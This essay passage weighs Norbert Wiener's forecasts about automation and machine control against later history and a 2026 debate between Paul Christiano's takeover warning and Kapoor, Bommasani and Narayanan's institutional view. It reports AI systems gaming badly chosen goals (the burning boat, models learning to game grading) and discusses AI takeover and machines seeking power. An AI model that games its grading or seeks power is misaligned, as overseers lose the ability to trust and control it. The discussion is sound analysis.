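Wiener's forecast about jobs was wrong. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he predicted that the new machinery would take ten to twenty years to become established, and thought it "perfectly clear" that the resulting unemployment would make the Depression look like a pleasant joke. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed at the worst point of the Depression, and the rate came nowhere near that by 1970. In the preface to *God and Golem* he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural", when the American rate was about 5 per cent and falling. Burck, who wrote the same year that computers would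 not sharply raise unemployment, was right about the decades that followed.

Automatic factories arrived slowly and incompletely. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, within the ten to twenty years Wiener had predicted. But American factories went on adding workers overall until 1979, and factories that run almost without people remain unusual. Wiener was right that machines could do the work, but businesses adopted them at a different pace than he expected. He also seems to have underestimated how many new jobs people would find.

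Wiener's best-known forecast, the industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty", is harder to judge, because he expected it only if employers did not change how they valued people. Governments and unions had some influence over employers, and he was trying to give them a reason to use it. A forecast made to prevent something has not failed just because the thing did not happen, but calling it a success requires evidence that the warning helped, and there is little evidence that Wiener's did.

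Wiener's warnings about losing control had no dates. He said in 1960 that the dominance of machines was coming nearer, which is compatible with almost any later history. How much we can learn from the years since then depends on how likely people thought the disaster was. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is about a 55 per cent chance that sixty years will pass without it. If the annual chance is 5 per cent, the chance of sixty years without it is below 5 per cent. Sixty quiet years are therefore strong evidence against the view that catastrophe was imminent in 1960, but weak evidence against the view that it was merely possible. The evidence is weaker still because learning machines were rare for most of that time.

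Machines have behaved in the ways that Wiener said would make them dangerous. He said that they would outplay the people who programmed them, as the checkers program did, and that they would satisfy the letter of a badly chosen goal, as the burning boat did. He also said that people would often understand what was happening too late to stop it, as in the 45 minutes at Knight Capital. He was much better at describing how machines go wrong than at predicting when society would suffer for it. Good had a similar record. He was decades too early, but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large neural network with a command of ordinary language, and the most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks that people talk to.

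### The warning in 2026

People are again putting dates on the warning. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, a method descended from Wiener's plan to have an expert translator mark the machine's work. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped bring learning back to the centre of AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

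Christiano's diagnosis is close to Wiener's, since the score is what Wiener called a "colorful imitation" of the help people want. Christiano's conclusion draws more on Good, because it describes a takeover in which machines end up in charge, whereas Wiener's war machine ruins its owners by playing the game they gave it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan opposed this view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Their argument differs from Lloyd's because they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will depend less on what it can do than on how quickly people and organisations change, and they do not assume that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence.

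The history of the automatic factory supports their view. Wiener's forecast about jobs failed largely because he expected organisations to adopt machines as fast as engineers could build them. But organisations sometimes move quickly, as the American military seems to have done with Maven, which helped it strike a thousand targets in a day. A machine trying to gain power also might not wait for anyone to adopt it.

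Both views fit Wiener's point that a machine can learn as the checkers program did only where success is clear. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where people can verify success and its performance on open-ended ones, and this is one reason they doubt that AI will soon do everything people do. Christiano worries about what models learn when developers score them on open-ended tasks even though people can't verify success.

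Christiano's three years end in November 2029. If "a high risk" means 30 per cent, there is a 70 per cent chance that no takeover will happen by then even if he is right, and people could then mistake his warning for a failed prediction.
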